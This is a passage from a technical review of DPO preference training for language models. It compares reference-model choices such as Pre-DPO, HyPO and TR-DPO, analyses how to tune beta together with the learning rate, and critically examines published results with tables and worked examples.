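Pre-DPO does well even though it deliberately uses a reference already trained on the pairs. The amount of training may explain why the two findings differ. Pan and colleagues trained their references for one epoch, while Kim and colleagues followed the recipe for Zephyr, whose final model was trained with DPO for three epochs. A reference for Pre-DPO should probably come from a run short enough that it hasn't memorised the preference labels.

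The papers also disagree about the starting weights. Kim and colleagues considered restarting from the supervised checkpoint at every step, as Pre-DPO does, but decided against it, partly because the loss started much higher. This is expected, because the reference is ahead of the policy. With a beta of 0.1 and the average lead of 13.5 after the OpenOrca step, a pair's loss would start at 1.58. A higher starting loss of this kind isn't a sign of instability, and Pre-DPO's results suggest that it does no harm.

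A self-made reference inherits the mistakes of the run that produced it. If the first run learned some wrong labels, the second run gives those pairs extra weight. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, found a related problem when they ran three rounds of DPO with 10% of the labels deliberately reversed. Each round's model became the reference for the next, and performance fell in the last round.

### Correcting the reference pair by pair

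The remaining option keeps the usual reference but overrides it on pessimistic pairs. HyPO, from Yuan and colleagues, replaces the relative margin in the DPO loss with

$$m_\theta - \max(0,\, m_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $m_\theta$ is the policy margin. When the reference gives the chosen answer the higher probability, nothing changes. When it gives the rejected answer the higher probability, the loss treats its margin as 0.

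For the example pair, HyPO raises the reference margin from −4 to 0. At a beta of 0.1, the initial loss is 0.913 instead of DPO's 0.693, and the initial weight is 0.60 instead of 0.50. When the policy margin reaches 0, the weight is 0.50 with HyPO and 0.40 with DPO. Under the simple assumptions used earlier, the pair takes 7.3 units of time to reach a tie with HyPO and 8.9 with DPO. A pair that starts at a margin of −40 takes about 50 units with HyPO and 576 with DPO.

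However, HyPO's loss no longer corresponds to any one reference model, because the correction depends on which answer is labelled "chosen". If judges split evenly on the example pair, DPO would leave the policy at the reference margin of −4. HyPO would measure judgements for the chosen answer against a margin of 0 and judgements for the other answer against the original margin, so the policy would settle halfway, at −2. This distortion is small, but it means the closed-form optimum and its KL guarantee no longer strictly apply.

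The fairest test is the matched comparison mentioned earlier, in which both methods used the same settings and the starting checkpoint as the reference. Clipping raised ranking accuracy from 55.9% to 60.4% and the length-controlled win rate from 24.3 to 28.8. HyPO also won 55.9% of direct comparisons with the DPO model. Adding ordinary supervised training on the chosen answers to DPO, a common remedy, reached a length-controlled win rate of only 26.1. HyPO took 7.1 hours and DPO 7.2, so the correction adds essentially no time.

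The headline results are higher because they include two more changes. The reference is a SimPO-trained model of the same architecture, and the loss subtracts a further 10 from every relative margin, so the policy's margin must exceed the reference's by more before the gradient shrinks. This full version achieves an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO. The ablation on Llama 3 8B shows how much each part contributes. Its last column averages two kinds of win rate over a supervised and an instruction-tuned starting model.

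| Version | Length-controlled win rate, supervised start | Average change from full version |
|---|---|---|
| Full HyPO | 34.7 | 0 |
| Without the added margin | 33.2 | −1.5 |
| Without the SimPO-trained reference | 29.3 | −4.1 |
| Clipping alone | 28.8 | −4.2 |
| Standard DPO | 24.3 | −8.9 |

Clipping alone accounts for 4.7 of the 8.9 points, or about half. Most of the rest comes from the better reference, and the added margin contributes little without that reference. The ablation doesn't include plain DPO with the SimPO-trained reference, so it can't show how much clipping adds once the reference is good. Pre-DPO suggests that such a run would do well. In Yuan and colleagues' main comparison, SimPO scored 30.7 starting from the supervised model, and HyPO with a SimPO-trained reference and no added margin scored 2.5 points higher, a gain similar to those in the Pre-DPO table.

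General ability also needs checking. Yuan and colleagues say that HyPO maintains or improves performance on all their other tasks, but this doesn't hold for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The full version scored below DPO from three of the four starting models, with a fall from 54.7 to 49.7 for the supervised Llama. SimPO also dropped to 50.4 on that model, so the loss may have come from the SimPO-trained reference rather than the clipping.

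HyPO's main weakness is that it pushes the policy harder towards wrong labels than DPO does. For a mislabelled pair with a reference margin of −40 and a beta of 0.1, DPO's weight on the pair has shrunk to 0.02 by the time the policy gives both responses equal probability, while HyPO's is still 0.50. Before using HyPO, developers should read some of the pairs with the most negative reference margins. If many of the labels look wrong, they should clean the data first.

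### Cost, and which reference to try

The options differ more in computation than in code. As a rough rule, training takes about 6 operations per parameter for every token, and scoring text takes about 2. For a 7B policy and one pass over the pairs, the totals relative to ordinary DPO are:

| Reference | Compute | Extra model needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 1 | none |
| Outside 7B model | 1 | yes |
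| Outside 70B model | 3.25 | yes |
| sDPO | 1 | none |
| Pre-DPO, DPO model as reference | 2 | from a first run |
| Pre-DPO, SimPO model as reference | 1.75 | from a first run |
| HyPO, clipping alone | 1 | none |
| HyPO with a SimPO-trained reference | 1.75 | from a first run |

Scoring the pairs with a 70B model takes more compute than training the 7B policy on them. But the developer only has to do this once, and can reuse the stored margins in every later run on the same pairs, including the runs used to tune beta.

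The starting checkpoint is the best first choice because it takes no extra work and gives a baseline for judging the alternatives. If there is time for a second run, Pre-DPO is the alternative with the most consistent support, and it is especially convenient for a developer who can reuse a DPO or SimPO model already trained on the same pairs. Clipping is worth trying when the labels are reliable, since it only requires changing one line, though the evidence for it on its own comes from a single research group. The case for sDPO mainly supports ordering the data from easy to hard.

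An outside model is the hardest reference to recommend because the results depend on which models are paired, nobody can yet predict the gains, and the outside model may have been trained on the preference data. It is worth trying when it shares the policy's base model and there is a good reason not to start training from it. A comparison between any reference and the baseline is fair only if beta is chosen well for each.

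## Setting beta to suit the reference

Most DPO recipes start with a beta of 0.1. Zephyr and Tulu 2 used that value, and the documentation for Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines, still recommends it as a first choice. But the best values in published experiments range from 0.01 to 1, and much of that variation is due to differences in the reference model.

### Why the best beta depends on the reference

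Liu and colleagues compared the references at five values of beta. The table gives the length-controlled win rates when each supervised checkpoint was its own reference, with the policy's ranking accuracy on held-out pairs in brackets.

| Beta | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 (43.5%) | 8.50 (43.9%) |
| 0.1 | 14.03 (49.5%) | 9.38 (46.2%) |
| 0.05 | 13.29 (51.3%) | 9.96 (48.3%) |
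| 0.02 | 16.06 (54.4%) | 10.46 (53.6%) |
| 0.01 | 16.25 (60.5%) | 7.86 (60.5%) |
| 0.005 | 12.36 (70.4%) | degenerate (68.0%) |

Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B both did best with beta well below 0.1. The evidence is fairly good for Mistral-7B, whose runs at 0.01 and 0.02 average 16.2, compared with 13.7 for those at 0.05 and 0.1, a gap of about two standard errors. Tulu-2-7B's rise from 9.38 to 10.46 is within the noise, but its collapse at 0.005 is clearly too large to be noise. The smaller Qwen2-1.5B also peaked at 0.02, though its scores barely differed, and it degenerated only at 0.001.

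Other references changed the best value. These are the scores for Mistral-7B as the starting checkpoint:

| Beta | Itself as reference | Mistral-Instruct-v0.2 | Llama-3-70B | Its own DPO-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | not tested | 18.74 | 13.29 | 15.20 |
| 1 | not tested | 20.25 | 9.59 | 16.75 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 19.58 | 10.99 | 14.99 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 17.18 | 15.37 | 15.07 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 15.34 | 11.70 | 14.80 |

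With Mistral-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, the best beta was 1, a hundred times the best value for the ordinary reference. A beta of 1 was also best with the DPO-trained Mistral as the reference, and for Tulu-2-7B with Llama-3-70B as the reference. But the optimum is broad. With Mistral-Instruct-v0.2, every value from 0.1 to 10 scored within 1.5 points of the best.

The gradient weight on a pair, $\sigma(\beta(m_{\mathrm{ref}} - m_\theta))$, explains most of this pattern. It has fallen to 0.12 by the time the policy margin $m_\theta$ is $2/\beta$ above the reference margin $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For the example pair, that point is:

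| Beta | Reference margin −4 (the starting checkpoint) | Reference margin +2 (a stronger model) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.8 | +2.2 |
| 1 | −2 | +4 |
| 0.1 | +16 | +22 |
| 0.01 | +196 | +202 |

When the reference is the starting checkpoint and beta is 10, most of the gradient disappears once the margin has risen by only 0.2, so learning stops almost immediately and the model changes little. If the reference is weak, only a low beta lets the policy move far from it.

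A different reference still leaves the policy something to learn at a high beta. As beta grows, the loss on a pair behaves like

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\beta} \;\to\; \max\big(0,\; m_{\mathrm{ref}} - m_\theta\big)$$

so training raises the policy's margin to the reference's and then stops. This resembles distillation, because the policy copies how strongly the reference prefers one answer to the other. It copies in one direction only, though. If the policy's margin is already higher than the reference's, the loss leaves it there, whereas ordinary distillation would pull it down.

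At a very low beta the reference hardly matters, because the loss is approximately $\ln 2 - \beta(m_\theta - m_{\mathrm{ref}})/2$, whose gradient does not depend on the reference margin. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) discusses this limit, for a rescaled version of the loss, as a useful regime with less regularisation.

Liu and colleagues' scores mostly fit this account. Scores with the four references in the table ranged from 15.07 to 17.18 at a beta of 0.01, and from 10.99 to 19.58 at 0.1. A higher beta makes the policy follow the reference more closely, which helps only if the reference's margins are a good guide. Llama-3-70B's margins apparently weren't a good guide for Mistral-7B, which did best with that reference at a beta low enough to give it little influence. The pair's score of 13.29 at a beta of 10 doesn't fit, because by this account it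 should be lower than the 9.59 at a beta of 1.

An unsuitable reference can also make training collapse at a much higher beta. Tulu-2-7B degenerated at a beta of 0.005 when it was its own reference. With Mistral-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, it degenerated at 0.1 and at both lower values.

### What a badly set beta looks like

Ranking accuracy doesn't show when beta is too low. As beta fell from 0.1 to 0.005, Mistral-7B's ranking accuracy rose from 49.5% to 70.4%, while its win rate rose at first and then dropped below its starting level. Tulu-2-7B ranked 68% of pairs correctly at the beta where it could no longer write properly.

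The accuracy that DPO trainers log is no better as a warning sign. It counts a pair as correct when the relative margin is positive, so it measures improvement over the reference. For Mistral-7B, it changed only from 71.8% to 76.6% over the same range of betas. For the degenerate Tulu model, it was 75.0%, close to the 77.3% of the healthy run at a beta of 0.1.

The damage is visible in individual tokens. Liu and colleagues compared each token's log-probability under the trained model and under the reference, averaged over the UltraFeedback validation set. Most tokens became somewhat less probable, but a few changed by extreme amounts, and these extreme changes were more common at lower betas. A change of −10 in log-probability makes a token about 22,000 times less likely.

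The DPO loss can't prevent this because it uses only the total log-probability of each answer. In the example, a relative margin of 10 could come from lowering the log-probability of each of the rejected answer's 80 tokens by 0.125, or from lowering that of its last token alone by 10. The loss is the same in both cases, but the second change could affect many other answers that contain the same token.

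The end-of-sequence token, which makes the model stop writing, lost more probability than any other common token. A lower beta suppressed it more and produced longer answers. Even at the best beta, Mistral-7B's answers were on average 75% longer than before DPO. The token may lose so much probability because making the model less likely to stop widens many margins at once if the rejected answers in a dataset tend to be shorter.

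A developer can therefore detect when beta is too low by tracking average answer length, the share of answers that hit the length limit, and the log-probability of the end-of-sequence token in chosen answers. Reading twenty answers from each run also helps, because a reader can easily spot repetition and rambling long before they show up in the loss.

Setting beta too high with the ordinary reference has a less dramatic effect. The relative margin levels off after a few units, and the model wins about half its comparisons with its own starting checkpoint. The logged reward margin can hide this because it is multiplied by beta. A logged value of 2 means a relative margin of 20 at a beta of 0.1, but only 0.2 at a beta of 10. With a separate reference, too high a beta instead makes the policy copy the reference's preferences, including its mistakes.

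### Why beta and the learning rate belong together

Liu and colleagues' results don't make 0.01 a new default. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trained Ministral-8B with DPO on legal preference data and found the opposite, with accuracy lowest at a beta of 0.01 (70.1%), then 71.8% at 0.05, 73.7% at 0.1 and 72.9% at 0.2. At 0.01 the model also lost some of its ability to follow instructions, and its answers scored worse on conciseness. Each setting was run with one seed, but a later version of the model varied by only about 0.6 points across three seeds, so the 3.6-point gap between 0.01 and 0.1 is probably real.

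The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement, because beta also scales the gradient. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* argues that, at a fixed learning rate, the policy therefore moves little at very low betas, most at intermediate ones, and less again at high ones.

A simple stopping rule reproduces that shape. Suppose that training makes no further progress on a pair once the factor in front of its gradient, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, falls to some small tolerance $\tau$. The relative margin then ends at

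$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

if beta is above $2\tau$, and at 0 otherwise. The maximum is at a beta of about $4.6\,\tau$, the same peak that the paper gives. With a tolerance of 0.005, the relative margin ends at 0 for a beta of 0.01, 55 for 0.02, 29 for 0.1 and 5 for 1.

This describes plain gradient descent best; according to the paper, optimisers like AdamW often hide part of the effect. Liu and colleagues saw no sign of a dead zone at low beta, and their lowest values produced the most extreme changes. Even so, the two settings interact enough that tuning them one after the other can give misleading results.

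*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* shows the risk of tuning beta and the learning rate one at a time. It first tuned the learning rate with beta fixed at 0.2, then tuned beta with the learning rate fixed at its best value. The best beta was 0.2, but the differences were modest, and a learning rate chosen for 0.2 naturally favours 0.2 in the second search.

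### The Qwen3 grid

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough study of both settings in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the data for Olmo 3's instruction-tuned models, using the supervised checkpoint as both starting point and reference. Each DPO run made one pass over about 259,000 pairs, or 2,031 updates.

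Mahadik and colleagues trained every model size with the same nine combinations of learning rate (1, 2 or 4 × 10⁻⁶) and beta (0.01, 0.02 or 0.04). They then added more combinations for each size, bringing the total per size to between 10 and 18. They scored each model on four chat benchmarks, using a judge model, and on seven capability tests, including mathematics, science questions and instruction following.

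At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations differed by about 295 points of Elo, a rating scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The best model would beat the worst in 84.5% of comparisons. The best model was only 176 points above the supervised checkpoint, which it would beat 73.3% of the time. The worst model was about 119 points below the checkpoint it started from and would win only about a third of comparisons with it. A developer who tried only that combination could easily blame the checkpoint or the data.

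The best combination also depended on the model's size and purpose. Mahadik and colleagues took the best of the nine shared combinations, judged by the average of all eleven benchmarks, and used it for training on UltraFeedback. The last column of the table gives the resulting regret, where 0 means the combination was still the best of the nine and 1 means it was the worst.

| Size | Best for chat (learning rate, beta) | Best for capability tests (learning rate, beta) | Regret on UltraFeedback |
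|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 4B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 8B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 1.00 |

A beta of 0.01 gave the best overall average at every size. It was also the lowest value tested, so the true optimum could be lower, as Mahadik and colleagues acknowledge. Their study therefore doesn't show that 0.01 is best, or that lower values are safe. Liu and colleagues' models deteriorated quickly at 0.005.

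Settings transferred badly between model sizes. On chat benchmarks, the rankings of the nine shared combinations were similar at 0.6B and 1.7B, and similar among the three larger models, but the two groups' rankings were negatively correlated. By the overall average, the best combination at 1.7B was practically the worst at 4B, with a regret of 0.997. Settings did not always transfer better between models closer in size, since the best combination at 0.6B had a regret of only 0.287 at 8B. Tuning on a small model to save money is therefore risky.

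Run length may be a simpler explanation for the failure to transfer between datasets. UltraFeedback runs lasted 469 updates, less than a quarter as many as the others, and the best learning rate on UltraFeedback was the highest in the grid at every size. A shorter run may need larger steps to cover the same distance. From 1.7B upwards, the best beta on UltraFeedback was also the highest in the grid, 0.04. Training on both datasets for the same number of updates would help separate the effect of the data from that of run length. The lesson for a developer is much the same either way, because a new dataset usually changes the length of the run too.

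DPO's validation loss was a poor way to choose between combinations. Picking the one with the lowest loss led to an average regret of 0.62 on chat benchmarks and 0.50 on capability tests. At 0.6B, the combination with the lowest loss was the worst for chat. This is partly because the loss depends directly on beta. A relative margin of 10 gives a loss of 0.644 at a beta of 0.01 and 0.313 at 0.1, even if the two models are identical. But comparing only runs with the same beta didn't fix this, since the correlation between the loss and the overall average still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across sizes.

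Liu and colleagues used validation loss to choose a checkpoint within each run. Beta is fixed within a run, so this is different from choosing beta, but some of their settings may have had better checkpoints than the ones they scored.

Partial runs were far more useful. After 600 updates, about 30% of the run, the ranking of combinations by overall average correlated with the final ranking at 0.85 or more for the three smaller models, 0.76 at 8B and 0.63 at 14B. At 4B, the combination leading at that point also finished first. On UltraFeedback, chat rankings at about 30% of the run correlated with the final ones at 0.65 to 0.85. Stopping earlier was less reliable, and at about 20% the correlation for the 1.7B model was only 0.08.

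Each combination had a single training seed, so small differences between neighbouring combinations may be chance. The chat results don't seem to depend on the choice of judge for models of 1.7B parameters and above, where a second judge model ranked the nine shared combinations almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.90. The two judges disagreed at 0.6B.

### Letting beta vary during training

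A single beta treats every pair alike, and several methods try to improve on this. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) starts from an experiment on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. With the original pairs, whose two answers are close in quality, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered Pythia-1.4B's win rate from 42% to 33%. Replacing the rejected answers with ones from a supervised Pythia model widened the gap in quality, and a higher beta then helped.

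Their method adjusts beta for each batch. It computes the average reward margin $\bar M$, which is the base value $\beta_0$ times the average relative margin, compares it with a running average $M_0$ from earlier batches, and sets

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha(\bar M - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

where $\alpha$ controls the size of the adjustment. Take a base value of 0.1, an $\alpha$ of 0.6 and a running average of 1. A batch with an average relative margin of 20 has an $\bar M$ of 2 and gets a beta of 0.16. A batch with an average of 5 gets 0.07. The method also drops 20% of each batch, mostly pairs whose margins are far from the running average.

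On the dialogues, the full method raised the win rate of Pythia-2.8B from 51.5% to 57.1%. Adjusting beta alone gave 55.2%, and filtering alone gave 53.4%. The filter mattered more for the 410-million-parameter Pythia, where filtering alone raised the win rate from 26.2% to 29.0% and the full method raised it to 30.2%.

The gains on AlpacaEval 2 were smaller, from 40.4 to 43.4 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 21.0 to 23.6 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The Mistral figure deserves some suspicion, because the SimPO paper reported 26.8 for ordinary DPO on that model, and Wu and colleagues say they used the same settings. If they did, the same DPO baseline differs by 5.8 points between the two papers, more than twice the gain from adjusting beta.

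Wu and colleagues also tried giving each pair its own beta by the same rule, but this did worse than ordinary DPO. On a mixture with 40% wide-gap pairs, the win rate was 29.2% for ordinary DPO, 34.9% with a beta per batch and 16.8% with a beta per pair. They blame outliers, and the formula makes this likely because it doesn't limit how far beta can move. With the values above, a pair with a reward margin of −1 would get a beta of −0.02, which reverses the preference unless the code prevents it.

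Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, found a per-pair rule that does work. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates how the policy's margin on a pair would change if beta were slightly lower or higher. It does this without extra training, by moving the policy's token scores slightly away from the reference's or towards them. If the margin would grow at a lower beta, the pair gets a beta of $\beta/(1+\varepsilon)$. If it would grow at a higher one, the pair gets $\beta/(1-\varepsilon)$. The average beta over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

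Suppose the example pair's policy margin has risen from −4 to −1, so the relative margin is 3. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, and ignoring the step that rescales the token probabilities to sum to one, the estimated margin is −0.97 at the lower beta and −1.03 at the higher one. The pair's beta therefore falls from 0.01 to about 0.0099. Without the rescaling, the result depends only on whether the policy has improved on the reference. The full version includes the rescaling, which can change the result. Each adjustment is tiny, which is probably why this rule is stable where Wu and colleagues' was not.

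ε-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 26.8 to 35.6 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 40.3 to 46.4 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. On Arena-Hard the gains were 0.9 and 4.1 points. Lee and colleagues took the DPO scores from the SimPO developers' report and searched four learning rates and three values of $\varepsilon$ for their own method. What the comparison lacks is a run in which beta follows the same average path but is equal for all pairs. Such a run would show whether the per-pair differences matter or only the gradual change in beta.

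The two methods tend to make opposite choices, yet both improve on DPO. β-DPO raises beta when margins are large, while ε-DPO usually lowers it for such pairs and raises it for pairs on which the policy is unsure. A higher beta doesn't always weaken learning. For a given pair, it increases the gradient until the relative margin reaches about $1.28/\beta$, or 12.8 at a beta of 0.1, and decreases it after that. So ε-DPO strengthens the gradient on uncertain pairs, as Lee and colleagues intended.

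In the β-DPO example above, by contrast, both adjustments weaken the gradient. For a pair at the batch average, the gradient falls by about 47% in the batch with large margins and by 23% in the batch with small ones. Here the rule reduces the influence of unusual data, much as the method's own filter does.

Lee and colleagues argue that a large reward margin doesn't reliably indicate a good preference pair. One of their examples has a margin of 88, even though its chosen answer is little more than broken links and the label looks wrong. They say that raising beta would amplify this error, but at that margin the gradient is practically zero whatever beta is used for that pair.

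Later work has mostly produced more variants. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) adds a separate reward model for finer control. *SP^2DPO* (2026) uses a language model to analyse each pair and set its beta before training, because safety violations should count for more than style. It says a larger beta gives a stronger update, which is true only while the relative margin is small. *MixDPO* (2026) treats beta as a random variable that differs between comparisons. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) reviews the field and credits β-DPO and ε-DPO with real improvements, but notes that they reduce tuning without eliminating it. Both still need a base beta and a learning rate, so a well-tuned fixed beta should come first.

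### A tuning procedure

The search should cover beta and the learning rate together, with the starting checkpoint, reference and pairs all fixed.

1. **Choose the grid.** When the starting checkpoint is its own reference, betas of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 cover most of the good results so far. For a stronger reference, 0.1, 1 and 10 are a better start. For full fine-tuning of a model with 4 to 14 billion parameters, learning rates of 4 × 10⁻⁷, 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ are reasonable. LoRA may need much higher ones: the Ministral-8B runs used it and did best at 2 × 10⁻⁵.
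2. **Start all nine runs and pause them at 30%.** Each should begin from the original checkpoint, because *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) found that a model's abilities can depend on the path training took as well as on the final beta. Each should also use the learning-rate schedule of the full run. The partial runs in the Qwen3 study were stops along a full schedule, and a compressed schedule would be a different experiment.
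3. **Score them by their answers.** At least two chat benchmarks should compare each model with the starting checkpoint, with a few capability tests to catch damage elsewhere. Answer length and the end-of-sequence token can rule out a combination whose score still looks good.
4. **Finish the best three.** Nine runs to 30% and three to the end cost about as much training as 4.8 full runs. If two finalists are close, a second seed for each is a better use of compute than a finer grid.
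5. **Extend the grid if the winner is at its edge.** A best value of 0.01 in a grid that stops at 0.01 calls for a run at 0.005, with close attention to the signs of collapse.

With a larger budget, software that uses earlier results to choose each new combination can replace the grid. In Mahadik and colleagues' simulations, such methods usually beat random search when they could train two models at a time for as long as eight full runs take. They had no detectable advantage when there was time for only about two full runs in total.

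Beta needs a full new search when the reference changes, because using the same beta for different references can distort the comparison between them. In Liu and colleagues' results, Mistral-Instruct-v0.2 beat the ordinary reference by 5.6 points at a beta of 0.1 but by only 0.9 at 0.01. With each reference at its own best beta, the lead was 4 points. Beta also needs a new search after a reference reset, which acts like a lower beta, and after a switch to SimPO, whose beta is on a different scale.

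## Updating the reference during training

With a fixed reference, the gradient on each pair shrinks as the policy improves on the reference, so the reference has less influence on training. Lowering beta slows this decline. A reference reset, which replaces the reference with the current policy partway through training, reverses it by returning every relative margin to 0 and every pair's gradient weight to 0.5.

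### Soft and hard updates

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, call their version TR-DPO, for "trust region". It comes in two forms. The hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference every $\tau$ steps. The soft update moves the reference's weights part of the way towards the policy's after each step:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

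An $\alpha$ of 0 gives ordinary DPO, and an $\alpha$ of 1 keeps the reference identical to the policy.

Suppose beta is 0.1 and the policy margin on the example pair has risen from −4 to +16, reducing the pair's gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.12. A hard update sets the reference margin to +16 and returns the weight to 0.5. The loss then pushes the margin up from +16 as strongly as it first pushed it up from −4.

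On UltraFeedback, hard updates lengthened training by 2.9% and soft updates by 4.0%. Memory use is the larger drawback. Because the reference keeps changing, a developer has to keep it in memory instead of computing its log-probabilities once and deleting it.

### The argument from vanishing curvature

Gorbatovski and colleagues want to prevent the drift in which both answers lose probability to text outside the dataset. They look at the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its gradient changes as the weights move. One part of the curvature is proportional to

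$$\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(1-\sigma(-\beta m)\big)$$

where $m$ is the relative margin. This factor is 0.25 at the start, 0.10 when $\beta m$ reaches 2 and 0.02 when it reaches 4. The other part shrinks too. They hypothesise that a run which starts by lowering both answers' probabilities then gets stuck, because the flattened loss offers little to reverse the fall. A reset restores the curvature.

This argument is incomplete because resetting the reference restores the size of the gradient but doesn't change its direction, so both the preferred and rejected answers can keep losing probability. The mathematics shows that resets keep training going, but experiments are needed to determine whether they lead to a better model.

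The first experiment is a toy one in which a tiny recurrent network chooses among nine possible sequences. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned the network on three of them, then trained it for 200 epochs on one preference pair made from two of those three, with 100 random seeds. Ordinary DPO moved some probability to sequences outside the pair. TR-DPO, with $\alpha$ at 0.6 or $\tau$ at 8, lowered the probability of those sequences and raised that of the chosen one. This supports the hypothesis, but 200 passes over one pair is very different from a single pass over 60,000 pairs.

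### Results on real models

The next experiments used Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared 500 answers from each TR-DPO model with those of a DPO model trained with the same beta of 0.05. The table shows TR-DPO's share of wins minus its share of losses, in percentage points.

| Model | Dialogues, soft (α = 0.6) | Dialogues, hard (τ = 512) | Summaries, soft (α = 0.6) | Summaries, hard (τ = 512) |
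|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | +10.0 | +3.0 | +4.6 | +5.4 |
| 6.9B | −5.6 | +2.2 | −7.8 | +8.4 |
| 12B | +4.0 | +5.2 | −1.2 | −3.6 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\tau$ on the 2.8B model, so the results at that size are biased upward. Over the eight comparisons at the two larger sizes, the average lead is 0.2 points, which is no evidence of a benefit.

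In the summarisation experiment with hard updates, the dataset has 73,396 pairs and the batch size was 128, so a one-epoch run makes about 573 updates. With $\tau$ at 512, the reference changed once, 61 updates before the end. The learning rate had almost decayed to zero by then, and the remaining updates made up only about 1% of the run's total step size. If the stated settings are right, a change that late can hardly explain the lead of 8.4 points, which is one of the paper's main results.

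The Llama 3 8B results are much stronger. One set of runs started from a supervised checkpoint trained on UltraChat, and the other started from Meta's Instruct model, with preference pairs built from that model's own answers. Both used an $\alpha$ of 0.8 and a $\tau$ of 32, which gives 14 resets in about 477 updates.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, supervised start | Arena-Hard, supervised start | AlpacaEval 2, Instruct start | Arena-Hard, Instruct start |
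|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.5 | 3.2 | 24.9 | 19.1 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| TR-DPO, soft | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
| TR-DPO, hard | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

The gain of 9 points over the DPO row on AlpacaEval 2 can't be chance, since the standard error is 0.8. But that row may not be a fair baseline, because Gorbatovski and colleagues took it from the SimPO paper and did not train it themselves. Their own mildest settings scored close to it, at 17.2 for an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and 20.3 for a $\tau$ of 256, so their set-up doesn't seem to inflate scores. However, Yuan and colleagues got 24.3 from ordinary DPO on the same recipe at a beta of 0.01. The lead over that score is about 3 points, though comparisons between laboratories are rough. When training starts from the Instruct model, the gains are small on AlpacaEval 2 and mostly within the noise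 on Arena-Hard.

General ability was nearly the same after TR-DPO as after DPO. On MixEval, a mixture of knowledge and reasoning tests, the supervised Llama averaged 71.1 to 71.3 after TR-DPO and 71.2 after DPO.

### Settings that failed

From the supervised Llama, the best hard-update interval was 32 steps:

| Steps between resets | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 26.4 |
| 32 | 27.7 |
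| 64 | 24.3 |
| 128 | 21.7 |
| 256 | 20.3 |

Training and generation both became unstable below 16 steps. Soft updates worked steadily better as $\alpha$ increased to 0.8, but became unstable at 0.9. The best settings are therefore close to the unstable ones.

They also don't transfer. On the Pythia 2.8B dialogues, resetting the reference every 64 steps lost 51% of comparisons with DPO and won 30%, while resetting every 512 or 1,024 steps did well. The 64-step run had 19 resets, not many more than the 14 that worked best for Llama. When the same updates were applied to KTO, the Pythia model lost 79% of comparisons with ordinary KTO even with only one reset, at step 1,024.

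The soft-update results are hard to reconcile with the formula. If the policy moves at a steady rate and mixing happens after every step, the reference trails the policy by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ steps, which is 9 steps for an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and two-thirds of a step for 0.6. Resetting every 16 steps leaves the reference about 8 steps behind on average, so it should act much like an $\alpha$ of 0.1. Yet on Llama the two scored 26.4 and 17.2. On Pythia, an $\alpha$ of 0.6 beat DPO, although it should be a far more extreme setting than the 64-step resets that failed.

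Less frequent mixing would explain both results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes TR-DPO as making a partial update every fixed number of steps. A developer who copies a value of $\alpha$ should first check how often the training library applies it.

### Why a reset acts like a lower beta

Suppose every round of training reaches the exact optimum for the same reward $r$, and its result becomes the next round's reference. Each round multiplies the reference's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales them, so after $k$ rounds

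$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right) \;=\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta/k}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original reference. This is the optimum of a single round at a beta of $\beta/k$.

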